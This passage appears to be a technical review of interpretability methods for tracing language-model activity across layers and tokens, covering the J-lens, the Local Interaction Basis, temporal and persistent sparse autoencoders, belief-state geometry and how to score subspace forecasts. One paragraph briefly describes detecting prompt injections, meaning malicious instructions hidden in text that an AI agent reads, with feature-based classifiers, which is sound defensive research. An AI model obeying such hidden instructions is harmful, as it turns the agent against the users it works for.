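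The J-space part holds only 6 to 7% of the variance, so it is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector. The comparison rescales both swaps to the same size, so it measures influence per unit of length, not how much each part normally contributes. The result also follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on output words.

Questions that require an unstated intermediate fact are a better test. If the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6, and it did. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values while swapping the remainder reduced the 28% to 6%, so most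 of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8".

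Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. In another experiment, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed questions about a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-space therefore matters for some computations, but a model of the trajectory confined to it would miss much of what the network does.

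The directions also work in smaller models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested 19 open language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

That 2026 paper reports that in 18 of the 19 models, adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached only 52% at that depth but almost 99% at a later layer. Across all 19 models, the actual effects on other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the effects predicted from the vectors.

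### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions the average Jacobian favours. Take a direction v of length one at layer ℓ. Its effect τ tokens later in context c is the vector Kv. With subscripts on the brackets showing what the average covers, they define three quantities:

- Magnitude, a = ⟨‖Kv‖⟩_(c,τ), is the average size of the effect.
- Lag coherence, ρτ = ⟨‖⟨Kv⟩_τ‖⟩_c / a, is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and lower if it rotates or changes sign.
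- Context coherence, ρc = ‖⟨Kv⟩_(c,τ)‖ / ⟨‖⟨Kv⟩_τ‖⟩_c, is 1 if the effect, averaged over lags, points the same way in every context.

When we multiply the three, the denominators cancel and leave ‖⟨Kv⟩_(c,τ)‖, the length of the average effect. The largest singular value of the average Jacobian is therefore

σ = max ρc · ρτ · a,

where the maximum is over all directions v. Later singular vectors maximise the same product among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. For example, a direction with magnitude 4, lag coherence 0.5 and context coherence 0.3 scores 0.6. It ranks below a direction with magnitude 1 whose effect is the same everywhere.

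The same preference applies to the token directions. Each J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the right singular vectors of J_ℓ, where each weight is the singular value times the dot product of the corresponding left singular vector with the token's row of W_U.

The formula does not include the covariance of the activations. Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the selected directions may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, and prove it with a two-dimensional example. In the example, a change along either direction has an effect of size s in every context and at every lag. The effect always has the same sign along direction 1, but along direction 2 it changes sign from one token to the next, starting with a random sign in each context. The effects along direction 2 cancel in the average, so the J-lens keeps only direction 1.

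Now let the activations have variance β along direction 1 and variance 1 along direction 2. The selected direction then holds β/(1 + β) of the variance, or about 1% for β = 0.01. Swapping the two variances raises its share to about 99% without changing any Jacobian. The theory is therefore consistent with any share, so the low share measured in Sonnet 4.5 does not test it.

### A test with hidden states

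Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process whose output depends on states that an observer cannot always see. The process had three hidden states, each moving around its own ring of positions. At each step, a state either advanced by a fixed number of positions or jumped to a random position. Only some tokens revealed the states, so the transformer had to keep track of them between those tokens.

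The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, which updates a probability for each position. Ostrow and colleagues derived the singular value that the J-lens assigns to each hidden state in this filter. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

σ = m r / |1 − r e^(iθ)|, with r = m(1 − ε),

where m is the fraction of the belief that survives a step, ε is the chance that the next token reveals the state, and θ is the angle through which the state turns per step.

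With m = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the singular value is 3.8 for a state that stays in place, 0.57 for one that makes a quarter turn per step, and 0.40 for one that makes a half turn per step. Yet all three are equally predictable, because a known rotation loses no information. Like slow feature analysis, the J-lens therefore favors slow activity, and it can miss the fast but predictable rotations that dynamical components analysis would find.

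The formula predicted the order of the states well in the trained transformers. When the states differed only in how long they persisted, the J-lens ranked them correctly in every training run. When they differed only in rotation speed, it did so in every run at the embedding layer and in all but one run after the first block. The predicted order also held when a visible key sometimes reversed what a token revealed, which lowers context coherence, but these results were noisier. In particular, the least coherent state had much higher context coherence in the transformers than in the Bayes filter.

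Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory only on toy models, as they acknowledge. They propose a variant that multiplies each Jacobian by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, which favours effects that rotate by ω radians per token. This variant picked out the expected states in the toy task.

### The Local Interaction Basis

A method from 2024 avoids the cancellation by stacking the Jacobians instead of averaging them. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted to describe a network with directions that matter for later computation and that interact with as few others as possible. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, the method treats each earlier layer as follows:

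1. Run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest.
2. For every data point, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activations.
3. Stack all these matrices into one tall matrix and compute its singular value decomposition.
4. Rotate the activations onto the right singular vectors, drop those with singular values near zero and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

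The singular values of the stacked matrix depend on squared effects, so effects of opposite sign cannot cancel. Because of the whitening, the singular values also depend on how much the activations vary. In a linear network, the ranking matches that of balanced truncation with the final layer as the output.

The two-dimensional example with β = 0.01 and s = 1 shows how the methods differ.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
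|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 1% | 99% |
| Size of effect in each context | 1 | 1 |
| Size of average effect (J-lens) | 1 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square effect after whitening (Local Interaction Basis) | 0.1 | 1 |

The J-lens keeps direction 1 because its effect is consistent. The Local Interaction Basis ranks direction 2 first because typical activity along it changes the output ten times as much as typical activity along direction 1.

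Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with PCA on five small transformers that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 PCA directions that appeared irrelevant to later computation, and 3 from the new method. PCA also kept many irrelevant directions in the final layer. The new directions did not correspond more cleanly than PCA's to the individual frequencies that such networks use for addition. The new directions needed fewer interactions than PCA's to preserve accuracy across the attention layer in all five models, but across the next layer in only three.

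The results were clearer for small networks that classified CIFAR-10 images, which show six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The Local Interaction Basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the entire network (0.932 versus 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). PCA spread this distinction over several directions.

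To check that the network used this direction, Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value along it to the average for its true category, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention uses the correct label, so a gain is unsurprising if the direction matters, but accuracy would rise little or not at all if the network ignored the direction.

The advantage mostly disappeared in language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions with either the new method or PCA before the model's loss rose by 0.1. The new method allowed slightly more removals, but the results were noisy. Its first four directions mostly encoded position in the text, as PCA's did, and the others were hard to interpret. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model for which they could use more data, the new method's interactions were consistently sparser than PCA's.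 They concluded that the method in its current form does not work for large language models.

### Projecting before training a sparse dictionary

Sparse autoencoders represent an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They normally learn to reconstruct the whole vector, so they use part of the dictionary for activity that hardly affects the model's output. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tried removing this activity first. They computed the average Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B and projected the activations onto its leading right singular vectors, keeping 1,536 of 2,304 dimensions.

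They first tested the projection without a dictionary, by training simple classifiers that could use only a few activation coordinates. On 36 tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, the projected activations gave higher accuracy than the originals at both layers tested. On a broader set of 113 tasks, they did about as well at one layer and slightly better at the other. A projection cannot add information, so it must improve accuracy by making the relevant information easier to find in a few coordinates.

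Most of this gain disappeared once they trained dictionaries. Dictionaries for projected activations performed similarly to those for the original activations in three of four main comparisons on the 36 tasks, and the projection helped consistently in the fourth. Most of the improvement over existing dictionaries came from a new autoencoder design, which also worked without the projection.

The discarded third of the dimensions still contributed to the model's predictions. Noroozi and colleagues put the projected activations back into the model and measured its loss on a scale where 0% is the loss with the whole layer set to zero and 100% is the original model's loss. The projected activations scored 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that the missing 5 to 8% could still be a substantial loss. Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with a small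 average effect may matter in particular contexts. They also did not compare their subspace with a PCA subspace of the same size, so their results do not show whether choosing directions by influence works better than choosing them by variance.

### An average that resembles none of its members

Averaging Jacobians can hide structure that each of them has. Suppose the Jacobian in one context multiplies activity along two directions by 10 and 0.1, and the Jacobian in another context multiplies it by 0.1 and 10. Each Jacobian amplifies one direction 100 times as much as the other, but their average multiplies both by 5.05. Ostrow and colleagues construct a high-dimensional version in which every matrix has rapidly declining singular values, while those of the average are all equal.

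They also computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models, from the middle layer to the last layer one token ahead. When they plotted the singular values and singular vectors in two dimensions, the average Jacobian was separate from the individual ones. The plots do not show how much this affects the J-lens in practice.

This is a more serious problem for ranking directions than for interpreting one chosen direction. J_ℓ v is always the average first-order effect of v, even if no single context has exactly that effect. The successful swaps show that many J-lens vectors have the expected effect in individual prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the alternatives even when they averaged the Jacobian over as few as ten prompts, and that using the median instead of the mean made little difference.

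A few pairs of positions can dominate the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B. The largest Jacobians were mostly between a token and itself or its neighbours, or involved particular tokens that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Using only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average number of places where a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten, from 18.7 to 22.1. But it did not improve results on the multi-step questions, and using only the largest 1% gave a worse average than using all pairs.

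### Influence and prediction

The J-lens measures what would happen if someone changed an activation, whereas a forecast uses what tends to follow the activations that actually occur. Yan and colleagues identify a case in which the two agree. If the final state y is a smooth function of an earlier state h, and h is Gaussian, then the average Jacobian equals

Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

This is the matrix of the best linear forecast, with the same form as A = C₁C₀⁻¹ for a linear dynamical system.

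The average derivative and the regression slope can differ greatly when activations aren't Gaussian. For example, if y = h³ and h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1. Ostrow and colleagues point out that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues found that the discrepancy in Qwen3-8B was larger in layers further from the output.

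Other tokens can also make the Jacobian differ from a regression. Suppose y = Ah + Bu, where u is the activity at another token. The Jacobian with respect to h is A, but if u and h are correlated, a regression of y on h alone also includes some of u's effect. Nearby tokens in text are usually related, so the two could differ even if the activations were Gaussian.

Like the J-lens, the tuned lens applies a linear map at each layer of a language model, but its map is trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens was the best of three methods at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, whereas the J-lens showed "Mars" first. But on two-step questions, removing the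 J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens direction.

Influence on the output also does not show that a subspace has dynamics of its own. J_ℓ goes directly from layer ℓ to the end of the network, so it does not show whether the coordinates in a subspace at one layer determine those at the next. Kayal and Dashti tried to capture this dependence by fitting linear operators across layers. A direction can strongly affect the output even if its value at the next layer depends mostly on activity outside the subspace.

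The Jacobian from one layer to the next can reveal this problem. If V_ℓ and V_(ℓ+1) contain orthonormal directions for the two layers, and K is now the Jacobian between them at a single token, then

V_(ℓ+1)ᵀ K (I − V_ℓ V_ℓᵀ)

plays the part that A_zr played in the earlier linear system, measuring how strongly the discarded activity at that token feeds the kept coordinates.

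## Slow and fast structure across the tokens of a text

Jacobians describe how activity at one layer affects later layers. To follow a language model's activity along a text at a fixed layer, researchers more often use sparse autoencoders, and several recent versions account for token order.

A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately. From the activation vector x(t), it computes feature activations f(t), most of them zero, and then a reconstruction x̂(t):

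f(t) = σ(W_enc x(t) + b_enc)

x̂(t) = W_dec f(t) + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and σ keeps only the largest entries. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions and uses about 20 features per token. Training minimises the squared error of x̂(t). Each token gets its own small set of directions, so the autoencoder does not produce a single subspace, but a researcher can select a group of features and study the activity along their directions.

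The training loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens leaves it unchanged, as with PCA. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that minimising this loss amounts to assuming that features are independent across tokens and that every token needs about the same number of them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) argues that ignoring order is why many features respond to details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence, instead of to the topic.

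### Activity that depends on the position in the text

Lubana and colleagues checked these assumptions in two language models. The number of dimensions that activations occupied at a given position, measured across many texts, rose steadily through the text. The correlation between a state and an earlier one depended on their positions in the text as well as the distance between them. Averaging a lagged covariance over the whole text therefore mixes values that differ by position, which is a problem for methods that assume stationarity, such as dynamical components analysis.

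They also report that the span of the previous 500 states captures up to 80% of the variance of the current one. The projection uses the current state to set the weights on the earlier ones, so it is not a forecast. In 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture 22% of a random vector's squared length on average.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long activity lasts along the directions of single features. Let p(t) = dᵀx(t) be the activity along a feature's direction d. They defined the feature's persistence after τ tokens as

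R(τ) = (⟨p(t+τ)⟩_active − ⟨p⟩) / (⟨p(t)⟩_active − ⟨p⟩),

where the subscript means an average over tokens t at which the feature is active. R is 1 if the activity is still as high after τ tokens and 0 if it has returned to its average.

One experiment compared natural documents with a control that spliced together sentences from different documents. Each sentence stayed intact, but the text no longer stayed on one subject. Over a separation of τ tokens, persistence fell roughly as τ^(−0.32) in natural documents and as τ^(−0.87) to τ^(−0.92) in the spliced ones. At those rates, persistence after 64 tokens is 26% of its value after one token in natural text, but only 2 to 3% in spliced text. Most of the long-lasting activity therefore depends on the continuity of the document. This could be because the model retains the subject, or just because the subject recurs in later sentences.

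Luo and colleagues let each feature's activation at the previous token contribute to the reconstruction of the current state, which reduced the error by only 0.4 to 0.9%. Longer lags reduced it by less. Activations from spliced documents gave no improvement, so the effect is real. It is probably small because the current activation already contains much of what the model has taken from the context.

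### Making neighbouring tokens agree

Bhalla and colleagues' temporal sparse autoencoder reserves 20% of the features for high-level information and trains them to be similar at adjacent tokens. Writing f_H for these features and W_H for their directions, the loss for one token is

‖x − W_H f_H − b‖² + ‖x − W_dec f − b‖² + α L_contrast.

The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the remaining features fill in what is missing. The contrastive term compares N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. If z_i(t) contains the high-level features of text i, the term for that text is

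−log [exp s(z_i(t), z_i(t−1)) / Σ_j exp s(z_i(t), z_j(t−1))],

where s is the cosine similarity. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low if a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts, so giving every token the same features is not a good solution. But features that stay constant within each text are ideal, even if they encode something irrelevant such as its formatting, which is also a weakness of slow feature analysis.

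The comparison with other texts was important. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbours, classifiers using five features were 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the subject of an exam question and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 75% of the variance, about the same as two autoencoders that ignore token order (75% and 76%), and its features were better for identifying subjects. When Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a maths question, different high-level features switched on for each text. Some stayed active after their text had ended. Since the new text was unrelated, this suggests that the model had retained earlier context. This is more direct evidence of memory than persistence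 within one document, but it comes from a single example.

The researcher has to decide in advance how many features should be slow. Reserving half of them as slow raised accuracy at identifying the question by 9 points but lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 8. Comparing each token with one chosen at random from the 25 before it had a similar effect.

The preset group is also not reliably slow. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation vector. The jumps were smaller for high-level features than for the others in both models they tested. Luo and colleagues trained their own versions and found the same in Gemma-2-2B but the reverse in the smaller Pythia-160M.

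Agreement between neighbouring tokens may be the wrong training target for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly, so it trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that temporal autoencoders still have to reproduce the state at every token.

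### Separating what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues introduced, divides each activation into two parts:

x(t) ≈ D z_p(t) + D z_n(t).

The predictable part z_p comes from an attention layer that combines earlier states. A sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains as the novel part z_n. Training minimises

⟨‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖²⟩ + λ_s S(z_n),

where S penalises having many active features. (The conference abstract of *Priors in time* calls this a temporal SAE, but it is a different method from Bhalla and colleagues'.)

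The method divides the activity at each token into two parts. Both parts use the same dictionary D, so the context and the new information are not assigned separate directions in the space. The predictable part is not a pure forecast, because the attention layer uses the current state to select which earlier states to combine.

On stories, web text and code, the predictable and novel parts together explained 73 to 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, about the same as the best autoencoder that ignores token order. The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64 to 66%. This suggests that much of the predictable part hardly changes, since a component that is the same at every token adds length but no variance. A method that ranks activity by variance would therefore rank the predictable part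 far below the novel one.

Lubana and colleagues also split the activations by frequency into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. Order-blind autoencoders scored higher with the fast half (0.54) than with the slow half (0.35 to 0.37), despite the equal energy.

In 50 artificial stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. Some similarity is inevitable, because the predictable parts of neighbouring tokens combine almost the same past. But this overlap alone would not make similarity change at event boundaries, so this result is more informative than the smoothness of the trajectories.

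The main drawback is that the predictable part is not sparse, which makes it hard to interpret feature by feature. Training can also fail, because the novel part may do all of the reconstruction and leave the predictable part unused. This happened often with Llama models until Lubana and colleagues changed how the novel part selects its features. The method worked less well in a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, perhaps because late layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token.

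### A decay rate for each feature

Persistent sparse autoencoders let training decide how slow each feature should be. An encoder first computes sparse activations a(t) from the current token. Each feature then carries a state h forward,

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

and the decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states, x̂(t) = W_dec h(t) + b_dec. Training learns each λ_j together with the encoder and decoder, and keeps it below 0.999. If carrying a feature forward improves later reconstructions, its λ rises.

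This is a linear dynamical system with a(t) as its input and a diagonal transition matrix, so one feature cannot drive another. Its eigenvalues, the λ_j, are all real and positive, so the states can decay but cannot rotate. The decay rates stay fixed after training, whatever the text.

Most features became fast during training. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was about 0.44, a decay time of 1.2 tokens. The starting values hardly affected these results. Larger models had slower features, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

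Luo and colleagues compared all three methods with two autoencoders that ignore token order, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and trained all five on the same number of tokens. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in each batch, and Matryoshka trains a small dictionary inside a larger one.

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Features the decoder uses per token |
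|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 93.1% | 72.9% | 19–20 |
| Matryoshka | 91.0% | 70.7% | 19–20 |
| Temporal autoencoder | 92.4% | 70.2% | 19–20 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 91.3% | 62.3% | 2,661–3,678 |
| Persistent autoencoder | 93.3% | 72.5% | 476–560 |

Temporal Feature Analysis did worse here than in Lubana and colleagues' own tests, which used about twice as many training tokens. Its attention layer has about 1.07 billion parameters, so it may need more data. The persistent autoencoder activates only about 22 new features per token, but its decoder also uses what remains of earlier ones. With only the 20 largest states, it explained 92.1% of the variance in Pythia-160M, within the range of the order-blind methods, and 68.9% in Gemma-2-2B, slightly below their range.

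Luo and colleagues tested where the model represents the subject of a text. They spliced together exam questions from different subjects and trained linear classifiers to identify the subject at each token. They also averaged the features of an existing BatchTopK autoencoder over time. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect.

| Features | Variance explained | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features |
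|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random choice | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged with λ = 0.9, random choice | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK averaged with learned λ, slowest first | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent, random choice | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent, slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the persistent features, about 164 of them, held nearly as much information about the subject as the whole set. Learning decay rates for existing features did not have this effect, so the features and their rates have to develop together. When all features are available, simple averaging with λ = 0.9 is better at identifying the subject, but its reconstruction is poor.

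Averaging also makes the slow features slow. Their activations a(t) jump more between tokens than those of ordinary autoencoders, and only their states h(t) are smooth. In one spliced text, the cosine similarity between states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, but for activations the difference was only 0.03. Slow feature analysis rules out such averaging, which suits concepts that activate at scattered positions but makes smoothness poor evidence that the model itself has slow dynamics.

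The two sources of persistence can be confused, as in a test with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier at the end of the hidden instruction and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast features detected the injection best at first, but slow features kept the signal longer. The slowest feature in their published examples has λ = 0.918, so about 1% of its state remains after 50 tokens. Unless the classifier relied on much slower features, the late signal must come mostly from features that fire again. Luo and colleagues also suggest that repeated firing contributes.

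Slow features are also harder to interpret. When a language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activations, slow features scored 0.84 and fast features 0.93 in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones.

### Belief states and the dimension PCA finds

In some transformers, the directions of greatest variance are also the ones that prediction needs. The clearest examples come from training on hidden Markov models, for which the ideal predictive variable is known. It is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If b(t) is the belief as a row vector and the next token is x, the new belief is

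b(t+1) = b(t) T_x / (b(t) T_x 1),

where entry (i, j) of T_x is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and 1 is a column of ones. Two texts that lead to the same belief have the same probabilities for every possible continuation, so nothing else about the past can improve a forecast.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a linear projection of a trained transformer's final activations reproduced the fractal pattern that theory predicts for the belief states. Finding that projection required knowing the belief states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) showed that PCA could reveal the number of dimensions without knowing them.

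Each token in the synthetic data combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, two of which were generalised hidden Markov models. Nothing in the data marked the separate parts. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so a network that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracked the probability of every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both would predict equally well, because seeing a token does not make the beliefs about the processes depend on each other.

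Before training, reaching 95% of the variance took about 100 principal components. After training, it took 11, close to the 10 that separate tracking requires and far below the 135 that joint tracking would need at the same threshold. The result also held in a network with 480 dimensions, which was large enough for joint tracking.

The token embeddings, which depend only on the current token, already occupied about 12 dimensions, so the count alone does not prove that the components contain beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore also fitted linear maps from the activations to the five beliefs and recovered all of them accurately. When they varied one process at a time and applied PCA, the first two components for each process spanned a plane nearly orthogonal to the planes for the other processes.

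A likely explanation is that training only strengthens activity that improves predictions. Here the hidden processes were all there was to predict, so training would have strengthened little other variation. A transformer also rescales its activation vector before computing the output, so a direction with a tiny share of the variance has little influence unless the output weights are large. Important directions are therefore likely to have substantial variance.

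Even in this setting, PCA shows what the network has learned, which may be less than ideal prediction requires. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost information. The network still compressed its activity to about ten dimensions early in training. It later expanded into more dimensions when there was a lot of noise, but stayed near ten when there was little. In wide recurrent networks, the variance was spread over more components, so PCA gave no clear count of dimensions.

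### Why natural text may differ

Language models also form belief states when a prompt gives them a hidden process to learn. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression recovered the beliefs from the activations with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. In many cases the fit was better than the correct next-token probabilities alone would allow, so the activations contained more than the next prediction. Changing the activations to match another belief moved the model's output towards the prediction for that belief.

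These experiments show that the beliefs are present and affect predictions. They don't show that the beliefs have high variance, because the regression used the true beliefs to find them. Balcells and colleagues leave a search without the true beliefs to future work. Sequences with little or no dependence between tokens also gave surprisingly high R² values for beliefs computed from the last few tokens, so a high R² alone is weak evidence.

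PCA can work on a prompt that has only one structure to learn. Lubana and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model reads a random walk on a graph whose nodes are ordinary words. Two principal components of the activations reproduced the graph. But ordinary text gives a model many things to track at once, and a variable that matters over hundreds of tokens may contribute very little to predicting any single token.

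Jerpelea (2026) tested this with a hidden variable of known structure in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 per token and otherwise changed to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Its activations predicted the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on text in which the direction could change to any of the other seven.

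PCA showed the ring in its first two components, with the average activations for the eight states in the right order, but only when Jerpelea included tokens from after the first switch. Just after a switch, the activations still reflected the previous state, which was always a neighbour, and this pulled neighbouring averages together.

A direct search for a ring still found one, which explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages. An arbitrary ordering would explain 29% on average, because the fit uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight points can differ. The difference is modest, but the true ordering fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives, and the true ordering did not stand out in the two control models. According to Jerpelea, PCA missed the ring because the planted variable supplied only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, while most of the residual stream represented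 ordinary features of language.

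## Testing whether a subspace has captured the dynamics

Every method for choosing a subspace optimises some score, and the method tends to do best when researchers compare methods on that score. A fair comparison needs several scores and should use the same data and type of model for every method.

### A fair comparison

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by whole runs or texts. Neighbouring steps are so similar that splitting by step would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.
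2. Fit every subspace to the same training runs, with the same preprocessing and the same number of dimensions k. Use the validation runs to tune any other settings, such as the window length in dynamical components analysis.
3. Compute the coordinates z(t). For every method, fit the same type of transition model, such as z(t+1) ≈ Mz(t), and a linear decoder, x(t) ≈ Dz(t). The decoder is needed because the directions used to compute slow features or balanced states do not reconstruct the activity.
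4. Score the forecasts on the test runs.
5. Repeat with other values of k and a second type of transition model, such as one that uses two past states. A model that uses only the present state puts a subspace chosen with longer windows at a disadvantage.

To see how the choice of score affects the result, we add a weak drift to the earlier two-mode example. The drift has a correlation of 0.999 between steps. We keep one direction and compute the share of variance that each score measures.

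| Score | Fast mode, variance 4 | Slow mode, variance 1 | Weak drift, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state reconstructed | 80% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Next state predicted, within the subspace | 4% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Next state predicted, all activity | 3% | 18% | 0.2% |
| State after ten steps predicted, all activity | 0% | 7% | 0.2% |

Scoring a subspace by reconstruction favours the fast mode, as PCA does. Scoring it by how well its current activity predicts its own future activity favours the slowest direction, even if that direction has little activity. Scoring it by how well it predicts all the activity is a compromise, because a direction needs both variance and predictability to score well. This is the best single score for comparing methods because every method has the same target, but a fast mode with enough variance would still score highest when predicting one step ahead.

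The ten-step forecast in the table is a rollout, in which the model's output becomes its next input. It can expose errors that a one-step score misses. In the earlier example of a flattened circle, PCA keeps only x₁, and the fitted model predicts 90% of the variance in its next value. After ten steps the point is on the opposite side of the circle, so x₁ has changed sign, but the rollout predicts 0.61 times its original value. The R² is −1.6, much worse than predicting the mean. Yet a direct regression of x₁ ten steps ahead on its present value would be perfect. When a direct regression does much better than a rollout, the coordinates contain useful information but the transition model is wrong, often because it lacks part of the state.

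### Baselines

The no-change forecast is the most important baseline for slow activity. If a direction has variance v and a correlation of r between steps, assuming no change gives a squared error of 2(1 − r)v, while the best linear forecast gives (1 − r²)v. For the slow mode, these are 0.100 and 0.098. The fitted model has an R² of 0.90 but reduces the error by only 2.5%. (In Qwen2.5-3B, DMD reduced it by about a fifth.)

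Scoring the predicted change instead of the predicted state also helps. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) described each user of a tutoring platform with two variables: whether recent answers were better than expected, and whether the learner's activity matched the topics that needed work. On held-out learners, a simple model's predictions of the next values correlated with the true values at 0.94 and 0.98, but its predictions of the changes correlated with the true changes at only 0.61.

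Comparing a method with random subspaces shows how much it improves on an arbitrary choice. On average, k random directions in an n-dimensional space capture k/n of the variance, or 1.3% for ten directions in GPT-2 small, so they are easy to beat at predicting all the activity. Drawing the random directions from within the leading principal components is a stricter test.

In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used random planes to test rotational component analysis (RCA), which finds the plane with the strongest and most consistent rotation. They fitted RCA to activity in 44 brain regions of 25 resting mice, then tested whether the activity's position in that plane when a tone sounded predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. After scaling all planes to unit variance, they measured how steeply the probability of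 a response changed across each one. The slope was 0.151 for RCA, 0.078 for jPCA and 0.050 for PCA. RCA's slope was near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes, although its plane held only 0.6% of the variance, while PCA's held 87%.

This is a good test because RCA used neither the behaviour nor the task recordings to choose its plane. In another comparison, RCA had the strongest rotation in all six datasets tested. Chen and colleagues caution that this comparison is not an independent test, since RCA optimises the score being compared.

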